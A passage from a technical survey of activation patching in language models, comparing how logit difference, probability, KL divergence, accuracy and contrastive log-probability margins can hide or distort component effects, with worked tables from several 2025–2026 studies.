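Probability also has a floor at zero, which can hide components that hurt performance. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found two attention heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer and head number, counting from zero), that lower the logit of the right name. Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time over 500 prompts of the John and Mary type, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping the second "John" for "Mary", logit difference and KL divergence detected both heads, but probability missed 11.10.

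In the corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than that. The mean effect across heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, which put the cutoff for a harmful head at −0.027. A head had to remove nearly all of the remaining probability to reach that cutoff. Head 11.10 removed almost three-quarters of it, but its score of −0.022 was too small to be detected. With noise corruption, the right name kept an average probability of 0.13, and the probability metric detected both heads.

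A stronger corruption makes the problem worse. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three name tokens with unrelated names, the probability of the original correct name fell to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither of the harmful heads, but logit difference could still detect them.

Another version of the experiment corrupts only the first "John" and the first "Mary". It targets the three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, and the two harmful heads.

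| Corruption | Scalar | Name movers detected (of 3) | Harmful heads detected (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token swap | Logit difference | 3 | 2 |
| Token swap | Probability | 1 | 0 |
| Token swap | KL divergence | 3 | 0 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3 | 2 |
| Noise | Probability | 3 | 0 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 3 | 0 |

A researcher who used only KL divergence or probability here would have concluded that no head works against the right answer.

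This comparison may favour logit difference somewhat, because it treats Wang and colleagues' circuit as correct, and they used logit difference to find it. Logit difference also doesn't always find more heads. In another task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year. With token swaps, KL divergence identified head 10.7 as harmful and logit difference did not, while logit difference identified a helpful head that KL divergence missed.

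The choice of scalar matters less for the strongest components. Zhang and Nanda also tested a four-layer model that fills in the name of a function's argument in Python documentation. With token swaps, logit difference flagged heads at seven places, KL divergence at three and probability at two. All three scalars flagged the same two heads in the last layer, usually with the largest effects, and earlier work had found that these heads move the argument name to the output. The results differed for heads with smaller effects, some of which would presumably cross the cutoff in either direction after a small change in the data.

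Arithmetic in GPT-J gave the most extreme contrast. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan had scored MLP patches in 2023 with a formula based on relative changes in probability:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{p_r^{\text{patched}}-p_r^{\text{corrupted}}}{p_r^{\text{corrupted}}}+\frac{p_f^{\text{corrupted}}-p_f^{\text{patched}}}{p_f^{\text{patched}}}\right],$$

where $r$ is the right answer and $f$ is the answer to the corrupted problem. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the extremely sharp peak that this formula gives with token swaps, and traced it to the first denominator. A swapped number makes the original answer very unlikely. If its probability rises from 0.001 to 0.05, the first fraction equals 49, although the answer is still improbable. The division magnifies the differences between layers and turns a moderate peak into a dramatic one.

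### Saturation and thresholds

Heimersheim and Nanda plotted several scalars for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15, where the answer's logit overtook those of its last competitors, but the rank did not reflect the other changes. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produced a jump in probability. Log-probability levelled off after layer 17 and probability after layer 18. Someone looking for the decisive layer would probably have chosen layer 15 based on the rank and layer 17 based on the probability, and might have seen no single decisive layer in the logit difference.

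Log-probability levels off because it cannot exceed zero. Once the right answer is much more likely than any other token, its log-probability can barely increase, even if its margin over the other tokens doubles. Suppose, for example, that only two answers have any noticeable probability, and that the right answer's margin is 6 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. The table shows the recovery each scalar gives for the same three patches.

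| Margin after the patch | Recovery by margin | By log-probability | By probability | By accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 17% | 44% | 14% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 90% | 72% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 98% | 95% | 100% |

The first patch leaves the model preferring the wrong answer by a clear margin, but its recovery score by log-probability is already 44%. The last patch restores only two-thirds of the margin, but recovery looks almost complete on the other scalars. The components that supply the final third of the margin would be hard to identify using log-probability, since they account for less than 2% of its recovery.

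All the scalars in this table rank the patches in the same order, apart from ties in accuracy, because with only two possible answers, none of them falls as the margin rises. When other tokens also have some probability, the scalars can also differ in how they rank patches. For example, a patch that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount increases the probability of "Mary" at the expense of other words but does not change the margin.

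If several heads each add a little to the margin, accuracy can give all the credit to the one that happens to push the margin past zero. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous scalars for exploring a model. They still consider accuracy a good choice for testing a finished explanation, since researchers often care about whether the model gets the problem right.

They advise computing many scalars, treating agreement as stronger evidence than any one result, and trusting the logit difference most when the results conflict. They also expect the choice of scalar to matter less when a researcher has a complete circuit and only wants to confirm that it works, since all scalars should then agree. Experiments published in 2026 give reason to doubt this.

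### Ranking whole circuits

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how well different scores choose between two circuits of the same size. They kept the connections inside a circuit, replaced the signals on all the others, and let the model finish its computation. The replacements were activations from other prompts, average activations or zeros. They then computed three scores from the same runs:

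- KL divergence from the intact model, with a minus sign so that higher is better.
- Logit difference, which here means the average logit of the right answers minus the average logit of the wrong ones.
- Probability difference, the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones.

They judged the scores against a separate measure of which circuit was better. Using 100 new prompts, with activations from other prompts as the replacements, they counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. For the task about years, they instead counted how often the circuit gave a valid later year. A score misranks a pair of circuits if it is higher for the one that does worse on this test.

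Geng and colleagues used four tasks, including the John and Mary task, whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand, and ten small models built to contain a known circuit. They first made alternatives to each known circuit by swapping some of its connections for others. The table gives the percentage of pairs of alternatives that each score misranked.

| Tasks | Replacement | KL divergence | Logit difference | Probability difference |
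|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fourteen | Other prompts | 3.7 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| All fourteen | Zeros | 33.0 | 18.6 | 24.9 |
| John and Mary | Zeros | 19.5 | 78.7 | 74.4 |
| Later years | Zeros | 53.4 | 24.6 | 29.7 |
| Python documentation | Other prompts | 5.6 | 6.3 | 52.9 |

The pooled rates are fairly similar across scores when the replacement activations come from other prompts, but the rates on individual tasks differ much more, and no score is consistently the best. When activations were replaced with zeros, logit difference was wrong on more than three-quarters of the John and Mary pairs, and KL divergence was wrong on about a fifth. KL divergence did worse on the task about later years.

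The same pattern appeared in circuits found by four automated search methods. For the four tasks with hand-identified circuits, the pooled misranking rates were almost equal when the replacement activations came from other prompts: 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference. On the task about years, however, one method, ACDC, returned 30 different circuits that all did worse than the known circuit. Logit difference scored all 30 above the known circuit, and KL divergence scored none above it. When the replacements were zeros, KL divergence misranked all 30 and logit difference none.

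The two formulas reward different things, which may explain part of this. KL divergence penalises any departure from the intact model's output. With the logit difference used in this study, a circuit can improve its score by favouring the right answers more strongly than the intact model does.

Agreement between the scores was useful but not decisive. On the four hand-studied tasks, KL divergence ranked automatically found circuits wrongly in 4,618 comparisons, counting all three kinds of replacement. In 1,354 of these (29%), the other two scores were wrong too. Computing all three scores would have revealed a disagreement or a tie in the other 71%.

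Geng and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the replaced signals. A circuit still receives input from outside itself, and artificial input may disrupt one circuit less than another that matches the model's behaviour more closely. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that KL divergence misranked on two separate sets of prompts, and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, a partial restoration corrected the ranking on both sets. Changing the scalar therefore solves only part of the problem, because a different formula applied to the same outputs cannot undo the effect of unsuitable input.

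The losses were often small. For automatically found circuits on the hand-studied tasks, with replacements from other prompts, choosing the circuit that KL divergence favored in a misranked pair reduced agreement by a median of 0.67 percentage points. The experiments also test whole circuits rather than single patches, and they score a circuit by its answers, which it could reproduce through a different mechanism. Still, they show that the choice of score can reverse a ranking even between finished circuits.

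### Mild and severe interventions

How much the scalar matters may depend on how strongly the intervention disturbs the model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) developed confidence intervals for intervention experiments that remain valid even if a researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops early. It used them to compare three measures of disagreement between a model and a simplified version of it after matching interventions. Each intervention replaced some internal values with values from another input, and a swap probability determined how many.

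With swap probabilities up to 0.2, all three measures gave a match between the two models of 0.94 to 0.99 out of 1, with overlapping intervals. At a swap probability of 0.5, the match was 0.674 when Asiaee counted how often the models predicted the same class, but 0.578 when he used capped KL divergence. These two intervals were about 0.03 apart, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference.

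The intervals at mild settings were 0.067 wide, so the experiment could have missed a small difference there. The two figures at 0.5 also measure different things, since a capped divergence of 0.422 need not mean the same as disagreement on 32.6% of predictions. A researcher who required a match of, say, 0.6 would accept the simplified model on one measure and reject it on the other, but the figures don't show that the two measures would choose different explanations.

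Asiaee used the swap-probability design for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, so these numbers probably come from that network and not from a language model. His experiments on GPT-2 small used activation patching on the John and Mary task but scored it only by logit difference. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 95.9% and 97.2%. After 2,000 samples, the simpler of his two interval methods gave an uncertainty of about ±7 percentage points, too much to tell these circuits apart, while the other gave about ±0.5. A difference of a few points between scalars is meaningful only if it is measured with similar precision.

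### Changing which tokens count

A behavioural scalar usually reaches the reader as an average over many tokens, and the mix of tokens can decide the result. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, examined a common way to argue that early layers specialise in some task. They disturbed either the first or the last third of a model's layers by moving each layer's output 20% of the way towards its average at that position. They then measured how much accuracy the model lost on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with solutions, and on Wikipedia text. Writing $D$ for the loss in accuracy, their measure was

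$$\left(D_{\text{early}}^{\text{maths}}-D_{\text{early}}^{\text{Wikipedia}}\right)-\left(D_{\text{late}}^{\text{maths}}-D_{\text{late}}^{\text{Wikipedia}}\right).$$

A positive value suggests that early layers matter especially for maths. When the five audited models predicted the token three places beyond the visible text, the value was positive in all of them, including +2.5 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B.

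Li and colleagues then split the result by type of token. In Qwen2.5-7B, the value was +51.8 points for whitespace and negative for words, numbers and punctuation. Whitespace made up 8.1% of the tokens to predict in the maths solutions and 2.5% in the Wikipedia text. Excluding whitespace changed the overall value from +2.5 to −2.5. The sign also flipped in the other two models they analysed in full, from +4.3 to −3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B and from +4.2 to −1.3 in Gemma-2-2B.

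This result came from the late layers. Disturbing them raised accuracy on whitespace in the maths solutions from about 2% to between 79% and 95%, because the models then predicted a single space at 70% to 91% of all positions, whatever token came next. This gain counts as a negative loss for the late layers, and subtracting it makes the final value positive, so the early layers appear important for maths.

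Unlike a confidence scalar, accuracy depends on the right answer, so the fault here is different. The whitespace predictions counted as correct were correct, but the average was misleading because it gave credit for a default guess that happened to suit one body of text.

Li and colleagues also replaced accuracy, a yes-or-no measure, with a continuous margin, the logit of the right token minus the largest logit among the others, and report that the whitespace finding held. Changing the mix of tokens, however, reversed the conclusion. Their experiment disturbed layers and did not restore clean activations, so it has no recovery score, but a patching study that averages over different kinds of answer could have the same problem.

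### Confidence scalars remain untested

None of these experiments used the largest logit, the largest probability or entropy to score its interventions. No one seems to have published a comparison of a confidence scalar with a margin on the same activation patches.

Unlike the case against probability, which rests on patching experiments in real models, the case against confidence scalars rests on the arithmetic of swapped logits and on evidence from entropy neurons. Neither of these shows how often relying on confidence would mislead a researcher in an ordinary patching sweep.

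KL divergence can also be computed without knowing the correct answer, but findings about it don't fill this gap because it compares the clean and patched distributions token by token, and so detects a change of answer. If "Mary" has a probability of 90% and "John" 10%, and a patch swaps the two probabilities, entropy stays the same but the divergence from the clean run rises from 0 to 1.76.

A direct test would need little extra compute because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, computing another scalar takes little compared with running the model. The corruption would need to be chosen with some care. Zhang and Nanda designed their token swaps to make the corrupted prompts as ordinary as the clean ones, so average entropy should be about the same in both sets. The denominator of an averaged entropy recovery score would then be close to zero, making the score meaningless. Noise is more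 suitable if it lowers the model's confidence, as it probably does, because there would then be some confidence to recover.

The test should also include sites with smaller effects. Restoring the whole residual stream at the last token after the final layer reproduces the clean output exactly, so every scalar gives a recovery of 100% there. Recovery is more likely to differ between scalars at sites where patching restores only part of the computation, such as single heads and MLPs. The most informative result would be the proportion of these sites at which entropy recovery is positive and margin recovery is negative.

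## What does a contrastive log-probability margin fix?

The contrastive margin compares the right answer, $r$, with the foil, $f$. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token, so for answers of one token

$$\log p_r - \log p_f = \Big(z_r - \log\sum_u e^{z_u}\Big) - \Big(z_f - \log\sum_u e^{z_u}\Big) = z_r - z_f.$$

The shared term is the softmax normaliser, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels, and only two logits remain.

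The margin depends on which token has which logit, unlike a confidence scalar. If a patched run has the clean logits but with those of "Mary" and "John" swapped, every confidence scalar shows 100% recovery, but a clean margin of 3.5 becomes −3.5. If the corrupted margin is also −3.5, the margin shows 0% recovery.

### What cancels and what doesn't

The margin doesn't change if the same constant is added to every logit, or if the logits for "Mary" and "John" rise by the same amount. The second property matters more in practice. Some parts of the model only help to establish that a name should come next, and these raise both logits together. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because it excludes the effects of such components and keeps the effects of those that favor one name over the other. The log-probability of "Mary" alone would include both.

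The same cancellation can hide a patch that lowers the probabilities of both names and leaves the model preferring some other word. *Test, then Route* (2026), which studies how models follow conditional rules stated in the prompt, measures recovery using the logit difference between two labels. It also counts how often a patch flips the answer from one label to the other, but only when the two labels together have at least 30% of the probability. Researchers can also report each answer's log-probability separately to show which one changed, as *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does.

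A positive margin means that the model assigns the right answer a higher probability than the foil, and a negative one means the reverse. The margin also gives the odds between them, since $p_r/p_f = e^{z_r - z_f}$. It is measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models misleading examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, and patched in activations from a prompt with correct examples. Patching the last token's activation at a chosen layer and all later ones raised the average margin by 4.41 nats in a Qwen model and 2.64 in a Llama model, which multiplies the odds by about 82 and 14, respectively. Patching the chosen layer alone gave less than 2% of these gains.

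Multiplying all the logits by a positive number multiplies the margin by the same number, which is why the margin went from −1 to −3 under Patch B in the three-patch example. General confidence therefore affects the size of the margin but not its sign, and entropy neurons can still affect the size.

A circuit's logit difference can have the right sign but be much smaller than the full model's. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trained models so that a given behaviour would depend on fewer internal connections. In one version of GPT-2 trained this way, a circuit with 13 connections chose the right name on the John and Mary task 96% of the time but recovered only 58% of the full model's logit difference.

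The logit difference also suits the way a transformer computes its output. If $x$ is the final residual vector, $\sigma$ the number that the last normalisation divides by, and $w_v$ the unembedding vector for token $v$, then, leaving out the smaller details of the normalisation,

$$z_r - z_f = \frac{(w_r - w_f)\cdot x}{\sigma}.$$

Since $x$ is the sum of the attention head and MLP outputs, the margin is the sum of their contributions, apart from the common divisor. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. It adds 1 to the margin in favour of "Mary" regardless of what the rest of the model is doing. If only the two names have noticeable probability, the same component raises the probability of "Mary" from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%.

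### Choosing the foil

When the corrupted prompt has its own answer, that answer is usually the foil. It is normally the token that gains most from the change of prompt, so the margin tends to be clearly positive in the clean run and clearly negative in the corrupted run. It is usually also the same kind of word as the right answer, so boosts shared by both tokens cancel. If the foil for "Mary" were "the", a component that only promotes names would raise the margin. This may not matter much under a token swap, because both prompts call for a name, but noise could disrupt that component too, so that it appears in the results.

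When there is no second answer to use as the foil, a researcher can use the mistake that the model is likely to make. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tests models on scenarios in which a tempting shortcut conflicts with a practical constraint. The margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the shortcut. The patch copies the last token's activation from a prompt that states the constraint explicitly. It passes if it raises the margin by more than 1 nat when the constraint applies and changes it by no more than 1 nat when it doesn't. The second condition rules out patches that favour one of the answers whether or not the constraint applies. One nat is a fairly low threshold, since the typical gap in the study is about 3 nats.

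A single foil leaves open the possibility that the model prefers some third answer. There are two common ways to take more alternatives into account. One subtracts the mean logit of the wrong answers, and the other subtracts the largest:

$$z_r - \max_{v \neq r} z_v.$$

The table shows how much this can matter. The question has four options. A is the correct answer, and B is the answer to the corrupted prompt. Recovery scores are in brackets.

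| Run | Logits of A, B, C, D | A minus B | A minus mean of B, C, D | A minus strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Corrupted | 1, 4, 1, 1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Patched | 3, 1, 4, −2 | 2 (83%) | 2 (60%) | −1 (33%) |

The patched model chooses C, even though A's margins over B and over the mean are both positive. Only the last column shows that A isn't the top choice. The margin over the strongest alternative is always the smallest pairwise margin, so if it is positive, the right answer beats every alternative in the comparison. To establish that a model that always writes its most probable token would write the right answer, the comparison has to cover the whole vocabulary, not just the listed options.

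The drawback is that the strongest alternative can change between runs. Here it is B in the clean and corrupted runs but C in the patched run, so the recovery score mixes two comparisons. A boost shared by A and B no longer cancels once C is the strongest alternative. A fixed foil therefore seems sensible for measuring partial effects, with a separate check of whether the right answer ranks first.

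Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, combined a graded score with a check of this kind. They asked how a persona such as "good student" or "Asian student" changes a model's answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Each pair of prompts differed by one persona token, and they kept the questions that the model answered correctly under the first persona and incorrectly under the second. They then patched activations from the first run into the second. Their graded score, the relative logit difference, is

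$$\Delta_r = \Delta z_r - \Delta \bar z,$$

where $\Delta$ means patched minus corrupted and $\bar z$ is the mean logit of all four options. They chose it because a component can support the right answer by lowering the others, which the right answer's own logit would miss.

The mean includes the right answer, so a little algebra gives

$$\Delta_r = \tfrac{3}{4}\left(\Delta z_r - \Delta \bar z_{\text{wrong}}\right).$$

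The relative logit difference is thus three-quarters of the change in the margin over the average wrong option. That average gives a very unlikely wrong option the same weight as the most likely one. In the table's corrupted run, lowering D from 1 to −8 would give $\Delta_r = 2.25$, although B's logit would still be 3 higher than A's. Poonia and Jain's other measure, whether the right option now has the highest logit of the four, would correctly show no success.

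In Llama 3.2 1B, patching MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 gave consistently higher values of $\Delta_r$ across all ten pairs of personas. For the first MLP layer, patching only the persona token had nearly the same effect as patching every position. Poonia and Jain suggest that the early MLPs build a representation of the persona, which the later attention layers use. $\Delta_r$ isn't a recovery score, because they didn't divide it by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, so its size depends on how much there was to restore. The pair "good student" and "sharp student" gave noticeably low values in all three models tested. Poonia and Jain attribute this to the similar meanings of the two words, which lead the model to give the right answer nearly the same probability under both.

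### When several answers are right, or several are wrong

Some tasks have more than one right answer. After "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", any two-digit number above 45 will do. For tasks like this, *Beyond Patching* adds up the probability on each side and subtracts:

$$\sum_{y > 45} p_y - \sum_{y \le 45} p_y.$$

This avoids an arbitrary choice of one right year and one wrong year. But it is a difference of probabilities, so the normaliser doesn't cancel, and a patch that moves probability to words other than years shrinks both sums. Taking logarithms before subtracting would restore the cancellation:

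$$\log\sum_{y > 45} p_y - \log\sum_{y \le 45} p_y = \log\sum_{y > 45} e^{z_y} - \log\sum_{y \le 45} e^{z_y}.$$

When there is one right answer and one wrong answer, the margin equals the logit difference. Subtracting the average logit of the wrong years from the average logit of the right years also cancels the normaliser, but it gives a very unlikely year as much influence as a likely one.

Senthil Kumar dealt with multiple foils differently. He used the margin for the John and Mary task and for a task on matching verbs to their subjects, since each has one natural wrong answer. The other two tasks, continuing a repeated sequence and filling in an argument name in Python documentation, have several plausible wrong answers, and he scored them by the logit of the right answer alone.

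Using the answer logit alone brings back the problem the margin was meant to solve, because a connection that raises all the argument names equally appears to help. Heimersheim and Nanda call the answer logit "somewhat unprincipled" for a related reason, its arbitrary baseline, though they say it tends to work in practice. On the documentation task in GPT-2, Senthil Kumar's circuit recovered 110% of the answer logit but chose the right name only 41.5% of the time. This isn't necessarily an error, since the full model that sets the 100% mark may also be poor at the task. But the answer logit doesn't show whether the right name had a higher logit than the others.

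His accuracy measure already required the right token to outrank every listed alternative, so he could compute the margin over the strongest alternative from the same logits. These scores come from earlier, coarser runs, and he doesn't use them for his main results.

### Answers of several tokens

Many answers take more than one token. To score one, a researcher feeds the answer to the model token by token and records the probability of each next token, regardless of what the model would have written itself. This procedure is known as teacher forcing. The score of an answer $a = (a_1, \ldots, a_T)$ is

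$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid \text{prompt}, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}),$$

and the margin is $S(r) - S(f)$.

Suppose each digit is a token, the right answer is 35, and the foil is 38. Both begin with "3", so the log-probabilities of their first digits are identical and cancel. The second digits follow the same text, so their normaliser is the same and also cancels. The margin is therefore the logit of "5" minus the logit of "8".

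Now let the foil be 42. The normaliser still cancels for the first digit, but the model then predicts "5" after reading "3", and "2" after reading "4". These are separate predictions with separate sets of logits, so

$$S(35) - S(42) = (z_3 - z_4) + \log p(5 \mid 3) - \log p(2 \mid 4).$$

In general, the cancellation holds through the first token where the answers differ. Each later token contributes its full log-probability, which depends on every logit at that step. A patch that made the model less certain of the digit after "3", but didn't change its prediction of the digit after "4", would lower this margin even if it didn't affect the choice between "3" and "4".

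Length matters for the same reason. A log-probability is never positive, so an extra token can lower an answer's score but can't raise it. The extreme case is when one answer is the beginning of the other. Since $S(35) = S(3) + \log p(5 \mid 3)$, the answer 3 always scores at least as high as 35, whatever the question. The score of 3 is the log-probability that the output *starts* with "3", which includes every case where the model goes on to write 35.

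Adding the token that marks the end of the answer solves this particular problem, because 3 followed by the end token and 35 followed by the end token can't both occur. But answers of different lengths still respond differently to a general change in confidence. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) scores patches by the log-probability of a whole response that people preferred minus that of one they rejected. The patches replace one layer's activations in a base model with those from a version trained on human preferences, or the reverse. Suppose the preferred response has 80 tokens, the rejected one has 130, and a patch raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1 nats. The preferred response gains 8 nats and the rejected one gains 13, so the general rise in confidence lowers the margin by 5 nats even though the patch favoured neither response.

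Dividing each score by the number of tokens removes this effect, but it can rank a less probable answer higher. For example, a one-token answer with a log-probability of −1.5 has a probability of 22%. A two-token answer whose tokens have log-probabilities of −2 and 0, as might happen with a name whose first half makes the second certain, has a probability of 14%. Per token, the first answer scores −1.5 and the second scores −1, so the less likely answer scores higher. Where the task allows it, the cleanest solution is to choose a right answer and a foil with the same number of tokens.

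### A worked case: reading bar charts

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* applies the multi-token margin to two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. These models take images as well as text, but they still output text tokens, so the scoring is the same. Each model sees a synthetic bar chart and must give one bar's exact value as a whole number. The researchers then change one thing in the chart, such as the bar's height, and copy activations from the original chart's run into the altered chart's run.

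If the bar stands at 35 in the original chart and 40 in the altered one, the margin in any run $x$ is

$$M_x = S_x(35) - S_x(40),$$

and recovery follows the usual formula, with the original chart as the clean prompt and the altered chart as the corrupted one. The study used only pairs of charts on which both models gave the exact answer to both versions, with 500 examples for each kind of change. A score of 0 or 1 therefore refers to a run in which the model really did give the corresponding answer. The results say nothing about how the models fail.

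When the height changed, the top of the bar mattered most. Patching the image tokens around the changed top before they entered the language model's layers gave a mean recovery of 0.783 in Qwen and 0.936 in InternVL. Patching the part of the bar shared by both charts gave 0.328 and 0.490, even though this region covered more than twice as many tokens.

Another experiment swapped two entries in the legend. Restoring the legend's activations at a well-chosen layer gave a recovery of 0.967 in Qwen and 0.910 in InternVL. The researchers then kept this patch and, at a deeper layer, put back the altered run's activations for the words in the question that name the series. Recovery fell to 0.541 in Qwen and 0.701 in InternVL. Doing the same for the bar made almost no difference. The legend's effect seems to pass partly through the words of the question.

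The study's last experiment shows why a comparison with one foil may not be enough. The researchers took the bar's height from one chart and the axis scale from another, and patched both into a third. Suppose the third chart reads 20. The taller bar alone would make it 25, the doubled scale alone 40, and both together 50. The recovery score compares only 50 with 20, and that margin could rise even if the model used only the new height and answered 25. The researchers therefore also counted how often the combined answer scored strictly higher than all three others.

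| Model | Source of height and scale | Mean recovery | Combined answer scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | Two separate charts | 0.977 | 99.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | One chart with both changes | 0.977 | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Two separate charts | 0.803 | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | One chart with both changes | 0.867 | 99.6% |

With activations from separate charts, Qwen failed to rank the combined answer first in 46 of 500 cases. A mean recovery of 0.803 doesn't show how many such cases there were. The ranking includes only four candidates, so even when the combined answer comes first, the model wouldn't necessarily have written it in a free response.

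Every answer in this last experiment had two digits, so length favours none of them if each digit is a token. In the earlier experiments the original values ran from 2 to 55, and the study's formula has no correction for length and doesn't show an end token. A legend swap could then pair 32 with 3, and without an end token the margin would favour 3 even when the model correctly answers 32. Such pairs were probably uncommon, since at least three-quarters of the original values in the legend experiment had two digits. Length also affects recovery less than it affects the sign of the margin, because any part of the length penalty that stays the same in all three runs cancels when one margin is subtracted from another.

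## When does a margin mislead in its turn?

The contrastive margin's advantage over a confidence scalar is that it depends on which answer is right. But it uses only two of the vocabulary's logits, and a patch can raise it without repairing the task.

### Damage that scores as repair

Suppose the margin of "Mary" over "John" is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch then disrupts the model so badly that every token gets the same logit. The margin is now 0, so

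$$R = \frac{0-(-3)}{3-(-3)} = 0.5.$$

The patch has erased the model's preference for "John", along with all its other preferences, without restoring any information about "Mary". The formula still gives a recovery score of 50%.

A patch that does milder damage gets a smaller score. If a patch multiplies all the corrupted logits by a number $s$ between 0 and 1, the margin becomes $-3s$ and recovery is $(1-s)/2$. Shrinking the logits by a third scores about 17%, and halving them scores 25%. Entropy neurons shrink logits this way, so patching in a clean activation that made them more active would raise the margin of a corrupted run that prefers the wrong name.

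Shrinking the logits can't reverse their order, so it can't raise recovery above the score at which the two answers tie:

$$R_{\text{tie}} = \frac{-M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A patch can raise the margin to zero just by removing the model's reason to prefer the foil, without restoring any preference for the correct name. If the corrupted margin is −9 and the clean margin is 3, such a patch gets a recovery score of 75%. The score is zero if the corrupted margin is already zero, as it might be when noise removes the information that distinguishes the names. Token swaps are more exposed to this problem because the swapped prompt gives the model a definite reason to prefer the foil.

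The table compares three patches that all bring the margin from −3 to 0. In the corrupted run, the two names together have 90% of the probability.

| Run | Recovery | "Mary" | "John" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0% | 4.3% | 85.7% | 10.0% |
| Raise the logit of "Mary" by 3 | 50% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 5.5% |
| Lower the logit of "John" by 3 | 50% | 23.0% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| Make all 50,257 logits equal | 50% | 0.002% | 0.002% | 99.996% |

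The probability of "Mary" shows that the output has been flattened, because it falls when a repair should have raised it. Reporting that probability (or its logarithm) next to the margin is therefore an easy safeguard.

A margin can also mislead if a patch removes only the information about who gave the bag. The two names would then tie while both stayed far more likely than other words, and the output would look just like a partial repair. Patching the same site with an activation from an unrelated prompt can help tell these cases apart. If that gives the same recovery, the clean activation probably helped only by displacing the corrupted one.

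### A margin that rises because the foil falls

Lowering the score for "John" raises the margin as much as raising the score for "Mary" does. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) measured the two changes separately. The experiment adapts the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Here the prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning. For example, it might define "doctor" as "forest" and then ask for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", and the foil is "hospital", which the model associates with the usual meaning. A neutral prompt gives the same definition to a word with weak associations, such as "class".

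For this item, the margin in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct was about 16.8 nats on the neutral prompt and 8.0 on the conflicting one. The model still strongly preferred "forest", so accuracy would have shown no interference. Across 11 models, the familiar meaning reduced the margin by an average of 1.31 to 2.71 nats.

Wang then used the neutral prompt as the clean run and the conflicting prompt as the corrupted run, in five models with one to two billion parameters. These experiments only redefined words as their opposites, such as "small" as "big", with "tiny" as the foil. Wang patched the residual stream at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning in the definition, and the later word in the question. This brought mean recovery to 0.92–1.06 across the models.

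Patching fewer positions could give a worse score than not patching at all. In the instruction-tuned Gemma model, patching only the defined word gave a recovery of −3.33, and patching only the word in the question gave −1.20, but patching both gave 0.68. This is probably because patching only one word leaves the definition and the question referring to different words.

The table shows how the full patch changed each logit. It also shows a control in which Wang took the activation for the new meaning from a different item and left the other two unchanged.

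| Model | Right answer: same item | Right answer: other item | Foil: same item | Foil: other item | Margin: same item | Margin: other item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.39 | −12.79 | −3.13 | −5.34 | +1.74 | −7.45 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | −6.97 | −16.48 | −11.05 | −13.70 | +4.08 | −2.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.17 | −8.04 | −3.72 | −6.02 | +3.89 | −2.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | −1.78 | −16.92 | −5.60 | −8.03 | +3.83 | −8.89 |
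| OLMo-1B | −1.38 | −7.68 | −3.41 | −5.50 | +2.03 | −2.19 |

In four of the five models, the successful patch lowered the logit of the right answer, "big". The margin recovered because the logit of the foil, "tiny", fell further. A reader who saw only a recovery of about 1 might wrongly assume that the patch had raised the logit of "big".

That can still be a genuine repair. If the familiar word did harm by raising the logit of "tiny", lowering that logit is the right correction. Splitting the difference between the clean and corrupted runs into the same two parts shows whether the patch reverses the change the corruption made. These figures are also raw logits, which can all shift by the same amount without changing any probability, so a fall of 1.39 in the right answer's logit doesn't necessarily mean the answer became less likely. Separate log-probabilities would be easier to interpret.

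The control shows that a falling foil is weak evidence of repair. When the patch used an activation from another item, the foil's logit fell even more than under the successful patch, but the right answer's logit also fell sharply. Recovery was lower than under the successful patch in all 142 combinations of item and model, and mean recovery was below zero in every model. Ranking the patches by the foil's logit alone would have placed these failed patches above the successful one.

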